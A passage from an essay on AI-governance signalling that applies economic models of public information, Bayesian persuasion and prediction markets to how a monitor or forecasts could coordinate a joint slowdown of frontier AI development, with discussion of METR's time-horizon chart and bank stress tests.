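| Loss on each company's own code | If published | Slopes only | No, once a limit applies | Yes | Proposed, not agreed |
| Loss on shared hidden text | If published | Yes, per character | Partly, and misses later training | Yes | No |
| AI's effect on research, from staff surveys | If published | Poorly | No | Yes | No |
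| Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | If published | Yes, with the same tests | Only if outsiders choose the tests | Yes | No |
| Division of computing power | If published | Only with common definitions | Partly, through relabelling | Yes, with regular reports | No |

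## When a public indicator helps and when it causes overreaction

Each developer learns something from a public measurement about AI acceleration and about what its rivals now believe. Because developers care what their rivals believe, they may give the measurement more weight than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that this overreaction can leave a group worse off than if nobody had published anything.

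### The model

Many players each choose a number, and the right choice is an unknown number θ. For developers, the choice could be how much to slow development, and θ would be the slowdown that the danger warrants. Everyone sees a public reading of θ with precision α, and each player also has a private reading with precision β.

A player loses points for being far from θ, and also for being further from the other players' choices than the average player is. The weight on matching the others is r, a number between 0 and 1. Because matching is scored relative to the average player, its gains and losses cancel out across the group, so the group's loss is the average squared distance from θ.

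Each player does best by choosing (1 − r) times its own estimate of θ plus r times the average choice it expects from the others. Solving this for everyone at once gives the weight that players put on the public reading:

α/(α + β(1 − r))

The rest of the weight goes on the private reading. If r = 0.75, β = 10 and α = 1, the public reading gets a weight of 1/3.5, or 0.29. A player who cared only about being accurate would give it 1/11, or 0.09.

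To see where the extra weight comes from, suppose a public reading suggests cutting the pace by 20% and A's private reading suggests 40%. A's best estimate is about 38%. A knows that the others also lean a little towards the public reading, so it expects their average estimate to be 36.5%. It expects them to put that average at 35%, and each further layer of belief is closer to 20%. A ends up cutting by about 34%, although it thinks 38% would be right.

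All the players lean the same way, so any error in the public reading affects them all. The group's expected loss is

(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

which is 0.100 without the public reading and 0.133 with it. The loss gets back to 0.100 only when α reaches 5, half the precision of each private reading. If players used the reading only as much as its accuracy justified, the loss at α = 1 would fall to 0.091, so the damage comes entirely from their reaction.

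Morris and Shin conclude that a public body should publish the most accurate figure it can, or nothing if that figure would fall short of the break-even point. They add that players who rely on a public figure have less reason to gather information of their own. They cite Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance reports because officials felt that noise in the monthly figures was unsettling financial markets. They also cite Britain, where some blamed flawed earnings data for overly tight credit conditions in 1998.

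### How likely is the harm?

Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply with the same main title, argued that the model actually supports transparency in all but very special circumstances. According to the loss formula, making the public reading more precise does harm only if

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β

The right-hand side is largest when r = 0.75, where it equals β/8. So making the public reading more precise can hurt only if it starts out less than an eighth as precise as a private reading, meaning its typical error is at least 2.8 times as large. If r is one half or less, more precision never hurts.

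Svensson's condition applies to improving an indicator that already exists. For launching a new one to be better than having none, α has to reach (2r − 1)β. In the example, raising α from 2 to 3 reduces the loss, but the group would still be better off without the public reading. If r is 0.9, the public reading has to be at least 80% as precise as a private one. This threshold is always below 100%, which explains Svensson's other finding, that a public reading as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

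Morris, Shin and Tong reply to Svensson in *Social Value of Public Information*. They describe the 2002 result as showing that harm is possible in principle, and they credit Svensson with opening the debate about how much it matters in practice.

One part of the 2002 paper makes Svensson's benchmark less reassuring for AI. If the danger depends on the industry's overall pace, the average of the developers' choices matters. Private errors tend to cancel out in an average, but an error in the public reading remains. With five developers and the same precisions, the best weight on the public reading would be only 0.02, but developers would still give it 0.29. The expected squared error of the average choice would rise from 0.020 without the public reading to 0.092 with it. The public reading would reduce this error only if its precision exceeded 45, four and a half times that of a private reading.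 This calculation assumes that the developers' private errors are independent, but they probably overlap because developers use many of the same benchmarks, which would make pooling private readings less valuable.

James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, also support the original warning. They found that the warning becomes considerably stronger when the body that publishes the information can also act on it directly. A government that both reports on AI acceleration and regulates developers would be in this position.

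However, the model assumes that players reason through every layer of belief. A player who thinks that the others simply act on their best estimates would give the public reading a weight of 0.15. If all players thought like this, the loss would be 0.095, slightly lower than without the reading. With one more step of reasoning, the weight rises to 0.20 and the loss to 0.103. So the harm in this example depends on players reasoning at least two steps ahead. Heinemann and colleagues' students lowered their cut-offs by only about four points when they saw a common number. This suggests that public information may influence real people less than it influences the players in these models, although developers can employ people to think about their rivals full time.

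### When agreement has value of its own

Morris and Shin's result depends on the assumption that matching is a contest from which the group as a whole gains nothing. Angeletos and Pavan (2007) analysed a wider class of situations in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. Players who want to match one another always respond more strongly to public information, but whether they respond too strongly depends on how much coordination would be best for the group.

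We can change the example so that agreement is valuable in itself. Let each player's loss be (1 − r) times its squared distance from θ plus r times its squared distance from the average choice, and let the group's loss be the average of these. Players behave exactly as before, but now the weight they give the public reading is also the best one for the group. The loss simplifies to (1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), which always falls as α rises:

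| Public precision α | Weight on public reading | Group loss if matching is only a contest | Group loss if agreement is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reading) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.133 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.068 | 0.020 |

The same inaccurate reading that raised the loss by a third now lowers it by more than a quarter.

A joint slowdown looks more like the last column. It holds only if enough developers take part. If any one developer could cause a disaster by continuing, even a few who read the evidence differently could undo the efforts of the rest. But developers also copy one another partly for commercial reasons. A developer that speeds up because its rivals have done so is trying to keep its place in the market, and the industry as a whole gains nothing from that. A public indicator is therefore most useful when developers have already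 agreed to slow down together and need to know when. Without such an agreement, they may use it mainly to judge how fast they must move to keep up with their rivals.

Both columns also treat cutting the pace too much and cutting it too little as equally bad. If a disaster would be far worse than a delay, a reading that falsely reassures everyone is the main thing to worry about. (The model also has only one outcome whatever the precisions are, whereas in the yes-or-no slowdown game an accurate public signal could leave two.)

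### Telling only some of the players

A public body could also reduce the overreaction by informing fewer people. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that it should always make its information as precise as possible but, under certain conditions, release it to only some people.

If only a share P of the players see the reading, those who see it know that the others can't respond to it. They therefore give it less weight, as if they cared less about matching, and the weight becomes α/(α + β(1 − rP)). In the original example, showing the reading to half the players reduces the weight from 0.29 to 0.14. The group's loss is then 0.097, compared with 0.133 if everyone sees the reading and 0.100 if nobody does. With these numbers, the loss is lowest when about half the players see the reading.

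This is a good solution for a central bank worried about financial markets, but it works badly for a slowdown. If agreement is valuable in itself, the loss is 0.093 when half the players see the reading and 0.071 when all of them do. Developers that saw the evidence would also know that some of their rivals hadn't, so it could not become common knowledge. The developers left out would suspect, probably rightly, that the others were getting a commercial advantage.

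### METR's time-horizon chart

The AI industry already has something close to a headline indicator, the time-horizon chart. It plots the length of task that each new model can complete about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by how long a human expert needs, and its tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

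A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes. Its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third.

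METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The figure for any one model is much less certain than the trend. After METR (2026) added tasks in January, it still had only 31 lasting eight hours or longer, up from 14. In March, when it had roughly 230 tasks in total, METR (2026) said that the choice of tasks alone often made horizons uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. None of those tasks took over 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their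 human completion times are estimates.

At the current rate of doubling, a factor of two in either direction equals 3.6 months of progress. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 13 months of progress.

We can use Morris and Shin's model to ask whether a reading like the one for Opus 4.6 is accurate enough to be worth having. If we treat its interval as roughly normal on a scale of doublings, the standard deviation is about 0.9 doublings. If r = 0.75 and matching is a pure contest, the reading does more harm than good when developers' private estimates have a standard deviation below about two-thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6. It is quite possible that developers can judge the level of frontier AI that accurately, since they use their own unreleased models every day, but nobody has measured it. If agreement is valuable in itself, even a reading this imprecise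 helps.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error.

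Even an exact horizon could mislead people about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. METR's own update offers similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. AI acceleration depends heavily on the kind of judgement needed to design evaluations.

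### How people have reacted to the chart

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood as going from feverish to panicked in February 2026, when METR published its result for Opus 4.6. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists took METR's chart as proof that AGI was close, that people worried about safety took it as a sign of catastrophe, and that chief executives radically changed strategy. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, recommends the chart to policymakers who have time for only one indicator. None of these accounts links the chart to a specific share price movement or government decision.

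METR's staff have tried to calm people down. Understanding AI quotes a post in which David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph".

Strong reactions to a noisy figure can turn out to be right, even when they look like the overreaction in Morris and Shin's model, as this one does. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote that she didn't take the number literally, but that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November, the best models had reached about a working week, close to the top of her original range. Dismissing the February figure because of its error bars would have led to a worse forecast than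 taking it at face value.

The trend across several models would be a safer trigger for a joint slowdown than the latest point on the chart. But AI acceleration should appear as a change in that trend, which is harder to detect. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but finds that the data fit other growth curves too. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because the later doublings were harder, a constant doubling time could hide a real speed-up.

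## Designing what a monitor announces and when

If developers are only given a chart, each must decide for itself whether the trend has changed enough to matter. A monitor, a body that assesses AI acceleration and announces what it finds, could make that judgement for everyone and publish a verdict such as "red" or "green". It would need a rule for when to announce red. Information design is the study of which disclosure rule an informed body should commit to if it wants to influence what others do.

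### The most persuasive rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate but must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed it.

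A monitor could do the same. Suppose acceleration is dangerous in 30% of periods, and a developer gains 2 by slowing down in a dangerous period but loses 3 by slowing down in a safe one. The developer should slow down only if danger is at least 60% likely. This example leaves aside for now whether developers trust one another. Without a monitor, developers never slow down, because the 30% chance of danger is below that threshold.

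If the monitor announces red in every dangerous period and in a share f of safe ones, the probability of danger after a red is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7f). This is at least 60% as long as f is at most 2/7. At that limit, the monitor announces red in 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 50% of periods, and 40% of the reds are false. Developers who know the monitor's rule and these figures still slow down at every red, because the probability of danger is still 60%.

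| | Truthful rule | Most persuasive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red in dangerous periods | Always | Always |
| Red in safe periods | Never | Two sevenths of the time |
| Periods with a slowdown | 30% | 50% |
| False reds | None | 40% |
| Average gain to a developer | 0.6 | 0 |

Both rules bring a slowdown in every dangerous period, so the extra slowdowns under the persuasive rule are all unnecessary. The persuasive rule also leaves developers no better off than without a monitor, so they have little reason to let one in.

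The persuasive rule makes more sense when the monitor is itself unsure. Suppose that, on its evidence, the chance of danger is 90% in a sixth of periods, 45% in a third and zero in the rest, which again averages 30%. If the monitor publishes these percentages, developers slow down only when the figure is 90%, and half of dangerous periods pass without a slowdown. If it instead announces red whenever the chance is above 40%, developers who see red put the danger at 60% and slow down every time. A monitor that also counts the harm to people outside the industry could reasonably prefer to announce red. Every red announcement would be true by the monitor's definition, though developers would still gain more from the exact percentages.

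### Why deliberate false alarms are fragile

The calculation assumes the monitor is committed to its rule. In a safe period when the rule calls for green, a monitor that wants a slowdown would rather announce red. If it always did so, it would announce red in every period, and developers would learn nothing from the announcement and go back to ignoring it.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a body that follows its official rule with some probability and otherwise publishes whatever its superiors want. Suppose people who want a slowdown can sometimes force the monitor to announce red. If the monitor is 90% likely to resist them, its rule can include deliberate false alarms in up to about 21% of safe periods and developers will still slow down at red. If it is 72% likely to resist, the rule has to be almost completely truthful to have that effect.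 At 70%, even a truthful rule fails, because red then means a 59% chance of danger, which is too low for developers to slow down. A small loss of independence can therefore eliminate the monitor's influence.

The most persuasive rule also has no margin for error. If developers actually need to be 65% sure, a red that makes them only 60% sure won't slow anyone down, even in dangerous periods. A truthful red would still slow them down. Because outsiders see only the announcements, they would need a long record to tell whether the monitor was following its rule. Over two consecutive safe periods, an honest monitor following the persuasive rule would have an 8% chance of raising two false alarms, which would give its critics good reason to suspect bias.

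Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a test catches 90% of dangers and misfires in 10% of safe periods, about one red announcement in five will be false. A monitor can publish that figure in advance and defend it as the limit of current measurement. Announcing red when it knew a period was safe would be much harder to defend. The monitor could choose a crude test that misfires often, as the prosecutor does, and so avoid lying outright, but it would then have to explain why it passed over a better test.

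### When developers must also coordinate

A verdict can also help developers predict what the others will do. *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) studies a policymaker who commits to abandoning a regime, such as a fixed exchange rate, whenever its underlying strength is below a set level. Speculators who see the regime still standing learn that it is at least that strong, and are less likely to attack it. A monitor could similarly commit to calling off a planned slowdown if the danger was below a set level. If the slowdown went ahead, every developer would then know that the danger was above that level.

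Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, ask what to announce if players might settle on the worst outcome that their information allows. Their model has the same form as the earlier one in which a slowdown holds if at least a share 1 − θ of developers join. With a cost of 0.7 and private errors of 0.05, as before, their method gives these results:

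| What the monitor publishes | Danger above which a slowdown is certain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| The exact danger | 1.00 |
| Red above the lowest workable line, otherwise green | about 0.61 |

Publishing the exact danger gives the worst result, because carrying on together then remains stable at any danger below 1.

After a red announcement, by contrast, developers know only that the danger is above 0.61. With private evidence alone, the chain of reasoning that starts from very high readings stops at 0.7, where it meets the chain that starts from low readings. Red rules out the low dangers at which a slowdown would fail, so the chain from high readings can extend to every developer. Each developer then knows that all the others will slow down, but not whether they will do so because they fear the danger or because they trust one another to slow down. Inostroza and Pavan show that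 preserving this uncertainty about the others' reasons is essential.

Their result assumes that the monitor can't count on developers to choose the better outcome. If it could, it would lose nothing by publishing exact figures. A pass-or-fail verdict is also best only if higher private readings consistently point to greater danger. That condition fails in one of their examples, where no two-message rule prevents every avoidable bank default. A rule that also announces whether a passing bank's condition is middling or extreme prevents them all. Most importantly for AI, no verdict can guarantee a slowdown that always needs every developer to take part, because the chain that starts with high readings then can't begin.

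In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) let the designer send each player a different private message. To guarantee joint action, the designer must be able to put the players in some order, possibly at random, so that each is willing to act even if only those earlier in the order do. Under certain conditions, in the best plan either everyone acts or no one does, and the plan groups the cases that favour joint action with as many of the other cases as possible.

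We can apply this to the payoff tables for developers A and B by adding up the gains as they slow down one at a time. At the higher danger, the first to slow down loses 20 and the second gains 15.5, a total of −4.5. We then add an extreme case in which disaster is 90% likely if one developer continues and certain if both do. There, the first gains 4 and the second 71.5, a total of 75.5. One extreme case can therefore offset the losses from up to 16 equally likely cases of the higher danger. With a single public announcement and no private evidence, the first developer's gain of 4 has to make up for its loss of 20, so it takes five extreme cases to offset one case of the higher danger.

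On these numbers, private messages look far more powerful than a public verdict. But Morris and colleagues assume that the players know and trust the whole scheme. If a monitor told rival companies different things, each would have reason to wonder whether the others had received a milder warning. I think a public verdict is better for AI, even though it can guarantee a slowdown in fewer cases.

### What bank stress tests showed

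Bank supervisors have already tried announcements of this kind. In a stress test, they estimate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. They usually announce the results to reassure investors, while an AI monitor might need to raise an alarm. Both announcements depend on many parties believing the same verdict.

In February 2009, American supervisors began testing the 19 largest banking groups, which held about two thirds of the country's banking assets. They estimated that the groups could lose $600 billion over two years (Bernanke, 2010, *The supervisory capital assessment program*). The supervisors told ten groups to raise a total of $75 billion within six months, and published every group's estimated losses and capital needs. The government promised to supply capital if private investors did not. Nearly all of the ten raised the money in public markets.

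Share prices give some idea of which announcements mattered. *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) describes four announcements, two of which clearly lifted the weaker banks' shares relative to other banks' shares. One was the release of the results in May. The other, made earlier, clarified the terms on which banks could get government capital and came with an assurance that the government would not use the results to nationalise them. Investors were reacting to the plan for weak banks as well as to the measurement.

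The 2010 European test covered 91 banks, of which only seven failed, needing a total of just €3.5 billion. According to BIS Quarterly Review's *EU bank stress tests* (2010), critics objected that the test ignored a possible government default and so left out losses on most of the government bonds that banks held. The first reaction was still positive, and bank shares rose 2% on the next trading day. Euromoney's *European banking* mocked anyone who felt reassured and argued that the demand for $75 billion had made the American test credible.

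The European passes soon lost credibility. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) reports that two Irish banks that had passed later needed large amounts of capital, mostly from the Irish government. The European Banking Authority, which replaced the body behind the 2010 test, ran a second test in 2011 and published far more data. Dexia still passed, with a capital ratio of 10%, and then needed two bailouts, according to GlobalCapital's *What the stress tests don't tell us*.

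*Banking's Final Exam* lists weak authority among the reasons for the poorer reception of Europe's bank stress tests. The European bodies were new and had small staffs. They had little power to challenge the figures banks submitted and could not force a bank to raise capital.

The contrast between these cases suggests that an announcement works better if its author can find bad news and if everyone knows what will happen next. But the cases do not prove that disclosure ended the American panic. The government promised capital along with the test, and Bernanke was defending a programme he had run. Heitz and Wheeler's *Bank Stress Test Disclosures* cites six studies of stress tests, with mixed results on how much investors learned from the announcements.

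### Choices for an AI monitor

Two alert levels are enough if developers have agreed on one joint step, such as delaying their next large training runs. A third, middle level is worth adding only if it triggers its own step, such as admitting more inspectors. If it required nothing, a monitor under pressure would be tempted to announce it instead of the highest alert, and developers would have to guess how their rivals understood it.

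The monitor should report on fixed dates. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows how a promised announcement date can keep people coordinated. In its two-player example, a player can attack a regime at once for a payoff of 1, or hold back and get 2 if the regime survives and 0 if it falls. The authority promises to announce on a set date whether the regime is already doomed, given any attacks so far. A player who waits and then attacks after an alert gets 1 minus a penalty for the delay.

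Waiting for the announcement reduces a player's payoff, so someone who meant to attack regardless would not wait, and anyone who does wait must intend to follow the announcement. If the regime has a 10% chance of surviving whatever the players do, both wait as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of the payoff from attacking at once. The same announcement made at the start would not work, because the players would not have had to wait for it. In a slowdown, attacking would mean a developer going back to full speed. A monitor could promise to announce within weeks whether the slowdown can still hold, which would give a nervous developer a reason not to leave early.

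How often the monitor should report depends on how quickly AI changes. With METR's time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, an annual verdict would come only once every three doublings or so. Quarterly reports would be better, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so the monitor would need continuous access instead of a new investigation each time. It should also be able to announce a red between scheduled reports if a measurement crosses a threshold developers agreed on beforehand. If it could choose freely when to speak, developers would try to guess why it had spoken then.

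Developers will want the right to redact commercial secrets, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. They could be allowed to redact the evidence, but not the verdict or its date. The monitor should announce whether any redaction affected its conclusion, and inspectors acceptable to the other developers should see the full evidence. The monitor also has good reasons to keep some things secret. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, explains that the Federal Reserve did not publish its full models partly because banks might copy them, which would make the tests easier to pass and leave every bank with the same blind spots.

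A simple verdict helps developers coordinate. Publishing an exact figure can undo that benefit, but outsiders cannot check the verdict without the details. American supervisors published their methods two weeks before the results, and a monitor could do the same. It could then announce the verdict on the set date and release the detailed figures only after developers had acted. The public would have to trust the inspectors until those figures came out.

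Funding affects whether either colour is believable. People who want a slowdown might press the monitor to announce red, which makes red less convincing, while pressure from developers to announce green might let dangers through. If developers succeed 10% of the time, an otherwise truthful monitor misses one danger in ten. A levy on all developers, set for several years and paid whatever the monitor announces, would protect it better than voluntary grants. The levy would not help much if a developer could still end the monitor's access after an unwelcome verdict.

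Finally, everyone needs to know how to interpret a monitor's silence. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender that can choose which test results to disclose may still persuade its audience as well as one bound by a disclosure rule, provided that the audience responds to silence with the action the sender likes least. If the monitor wants a slowdown, developers would therefore carry on unless it produces evidence. But if a developer can block the evidence, developers and governments should treat silence as a sign of danger, because otherwise the developer would benefit from blocking it. So a missing report should count against whoever caused the gap, and the monitor must be free to announce that a developer has refused it access.

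Silence can also be reassuring. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies players who can revise their choices over time. The designer stays silent while enough of them choose the action it wants. If too few do, it releases a public signal that will probably make the rest slightly more confident, with a small chance of making them much less so. For example, a belief of 50% might rise to 52% nine times out of ten and fall to 32% otherwise. The promise of such signals is enough to keep everyone on the preferred action, and the designer has no reason to break it. This works only if all the players can see how many others are still taking part, which developers cannot yet do for one another's unreleased models.

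## Using forecasts and prediction markets as shared signals

Traders and forecasters can publish new estimates of AI acceleration every day without anyone's permission, whereas a monitor needs staff, access to developers and weeks of work for each assessment. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. When a contract trades at 70 cents, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it is 60% likely expects to gain by selling. Their trades push the price towards a rough average of their beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more. A forecasting panel produces a similar number without trading, for instance by taking the median of its members' answers.

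A market aggregates information if it produces the outcome that people would have reached by sharing all their private evidence (Vives, 2007, *Information and Learning in Markets*). Developers have reasons to mislead one another when they compare readings directly, so they could instead use such a market, where exaggeration costs money.

The price can also serve as a focal point, a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to. When racing together and slowing down together are both stable outcomes, developers need a public signal of which to expect, and the price can provide one. But they have to agree on a threshold in advance, or one developer will treat 50 cents as the signal to slow down while another waits for 80.

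### Better private evidence, sharper prices

In the global game, very accurate private evidence left only one possible outcome, as long as the public signal's accuracy stayed fixed. Angeletos and Werning (2006) drop that condition in *Crises and Prices*. Their players trade an asset before deciding whether to act, and its price is the public signal. Players with more accurate evidence bet more on it, so the price follows the facts more closely. Random trades keep the price from revealing the facts exactly, so the market pools evidence "without restoring common knowledge".

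In the basic version of the model, the error in the price equals the square of the private error times a constant, which is larger when there is more random trading and when traders are more cautious. Suppose the constant is 25. The outcome is unique only while public precision divided by the square root of private precision is at most about 2.5:

| Private error | Ratio if the public error stays at 0.25 | Error in the price | Ratio if the public signal is the price |
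|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 12.8 |

Better private measurements move developers further inside the limit when the public signal is fixed, but when the signal is a market price, they move developers past the limit once the private error falls below about 0.086. Slowing down together and racing together can then both be stable again.

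Angeletos and Werning find an exception for assets that are only loosely related to what matters. A developer's share price, for example, depends on many things besides the danger of acceleration, and these add noise. If that noise doesn't shrink as private evidence improves, there is again only one possible outcome once private evidence is accurate enough.

A contract on the slowdown itself is different because its price can be self-fulfilling. If the price is high, developers expect one another to slow down, so they do, and the price proves correct. A low price can likewise lead them not to slow down. In the version of the model where the asset's payoff depends on what the players do, each player's best choice is clear once the price is known, but more than one price can be correct. Whoever moves the price early might therefore decide the outcome.

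### When a forecast prevents what it predicts

Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and developers have agreed to slow down if the price reaches 50 cents. No price can then match the contract's expected value. At 50 cents or more, developers slow down and the contract is worth only 10 cents, so traders sell. Below 50 cents, developers don't slow down and the contract is worth 70 cents, so traders buy.

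If the response is less automatic, the price can be stable, but it isn't very informative. Suppose the chance of a slowdown rises steadily from zero at 40 cents to 100% at 60 cents. The price settles at 47.5 cents, where the chance of a slowdown is 37.5% and the overall chance of disaster is 0.625 × 70% + 0.375 × 10% = 47.5%. If the danger without a slowdown were 90% instead of 70%, the price would be 50 cents, only 2.5 cents higher, and random trading could easily hide that difference.

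Traders may also keep their evidence to themselves. Someone with strong evidence of danger could buy a contract at 30 cents, but if the purchase raises the price and a government responds by preventing the disaster, the contract pays nothing. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, show that speculators can have less incentive to trade on what they know when a government learns from the price and takes corrective action. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government sometimes does best by committing to rely less on prices. An AI regulator could do this by inspecting when the price is high and ordering a slowdown only if the inspectors confirm the danger.

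### Conditional questions

Conditional questions remove the contradiction. Forecasters give one probability of disaster if developers slow down by a certain date and another if they don't. A prediction market refunds all trades on the question whose condition isn't met. In the example, the two probabilities are 10% and 70%, and both can remain correct whatever developers do.

The AI Futures Project already makes conditional forecasts. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, then estimated a 19% chance that a deliberate slowdown would cause a delay of a year or more in reaching AI that outperforms top human experts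 at nearly all intellectual work (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). Adding the panel's forecasts to the project's timelines made the median date seven to nine months later. This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI arrives early or late, which would be wrong if rapid progress frightened developers into slowing down.

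The same connection can make a conditional forecast misleading about what a slowdown would achieve. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring:

| | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers slow down | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if they do | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster if they don't | 70% | 10% |

A slowdown reduces the danger in both columns. But a forecaster who doesn't yet know what the evidence will show should give a 36% chance of disaster if developers slow down and 21% if they don't, because developers mostly slow down when the situation is already bad.

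Forecasters can avoid this by answering separately for each kind of evidence. But many factors might affect both the slowdown and the danger, and just ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that it would be crazy to ask people for so many forecasts but that AI systems could produce them cheaply. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict, had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It is now testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

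Conditional questions can also help developers choose a measurement. METR (2025) and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Assuming that AI succeeded on a set of day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, since many participants already expected it to. A test based on month-long projects would therefore be the better shared signal, at least for these 18 people.

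Even supposing that progress had tripled, the two groups disagreed about the consequences. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as a halving of world energy use in a single year, while the experts' medians were all above 18%.

### How forecasts of AI have done

People have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

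The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public shows how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI passed the experts' forecast for a hard programming test soon after the survey closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it nearly reached the year-end forecast for METR's time horizon while the survey was still open. Epoch AI offers some evidence on the other side, from a survey of 421 people who predicted AI progress in 2025:

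| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming test, 2026 (experts) | 14% | 33% soon after the survey | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
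| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Todd |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey of 421) | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey of 421) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |

The 421 forecasters predicted most of the technical test results closely and were a little too optimistic on one. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The average forecast therefore depends heavily on whose forecasts are included.

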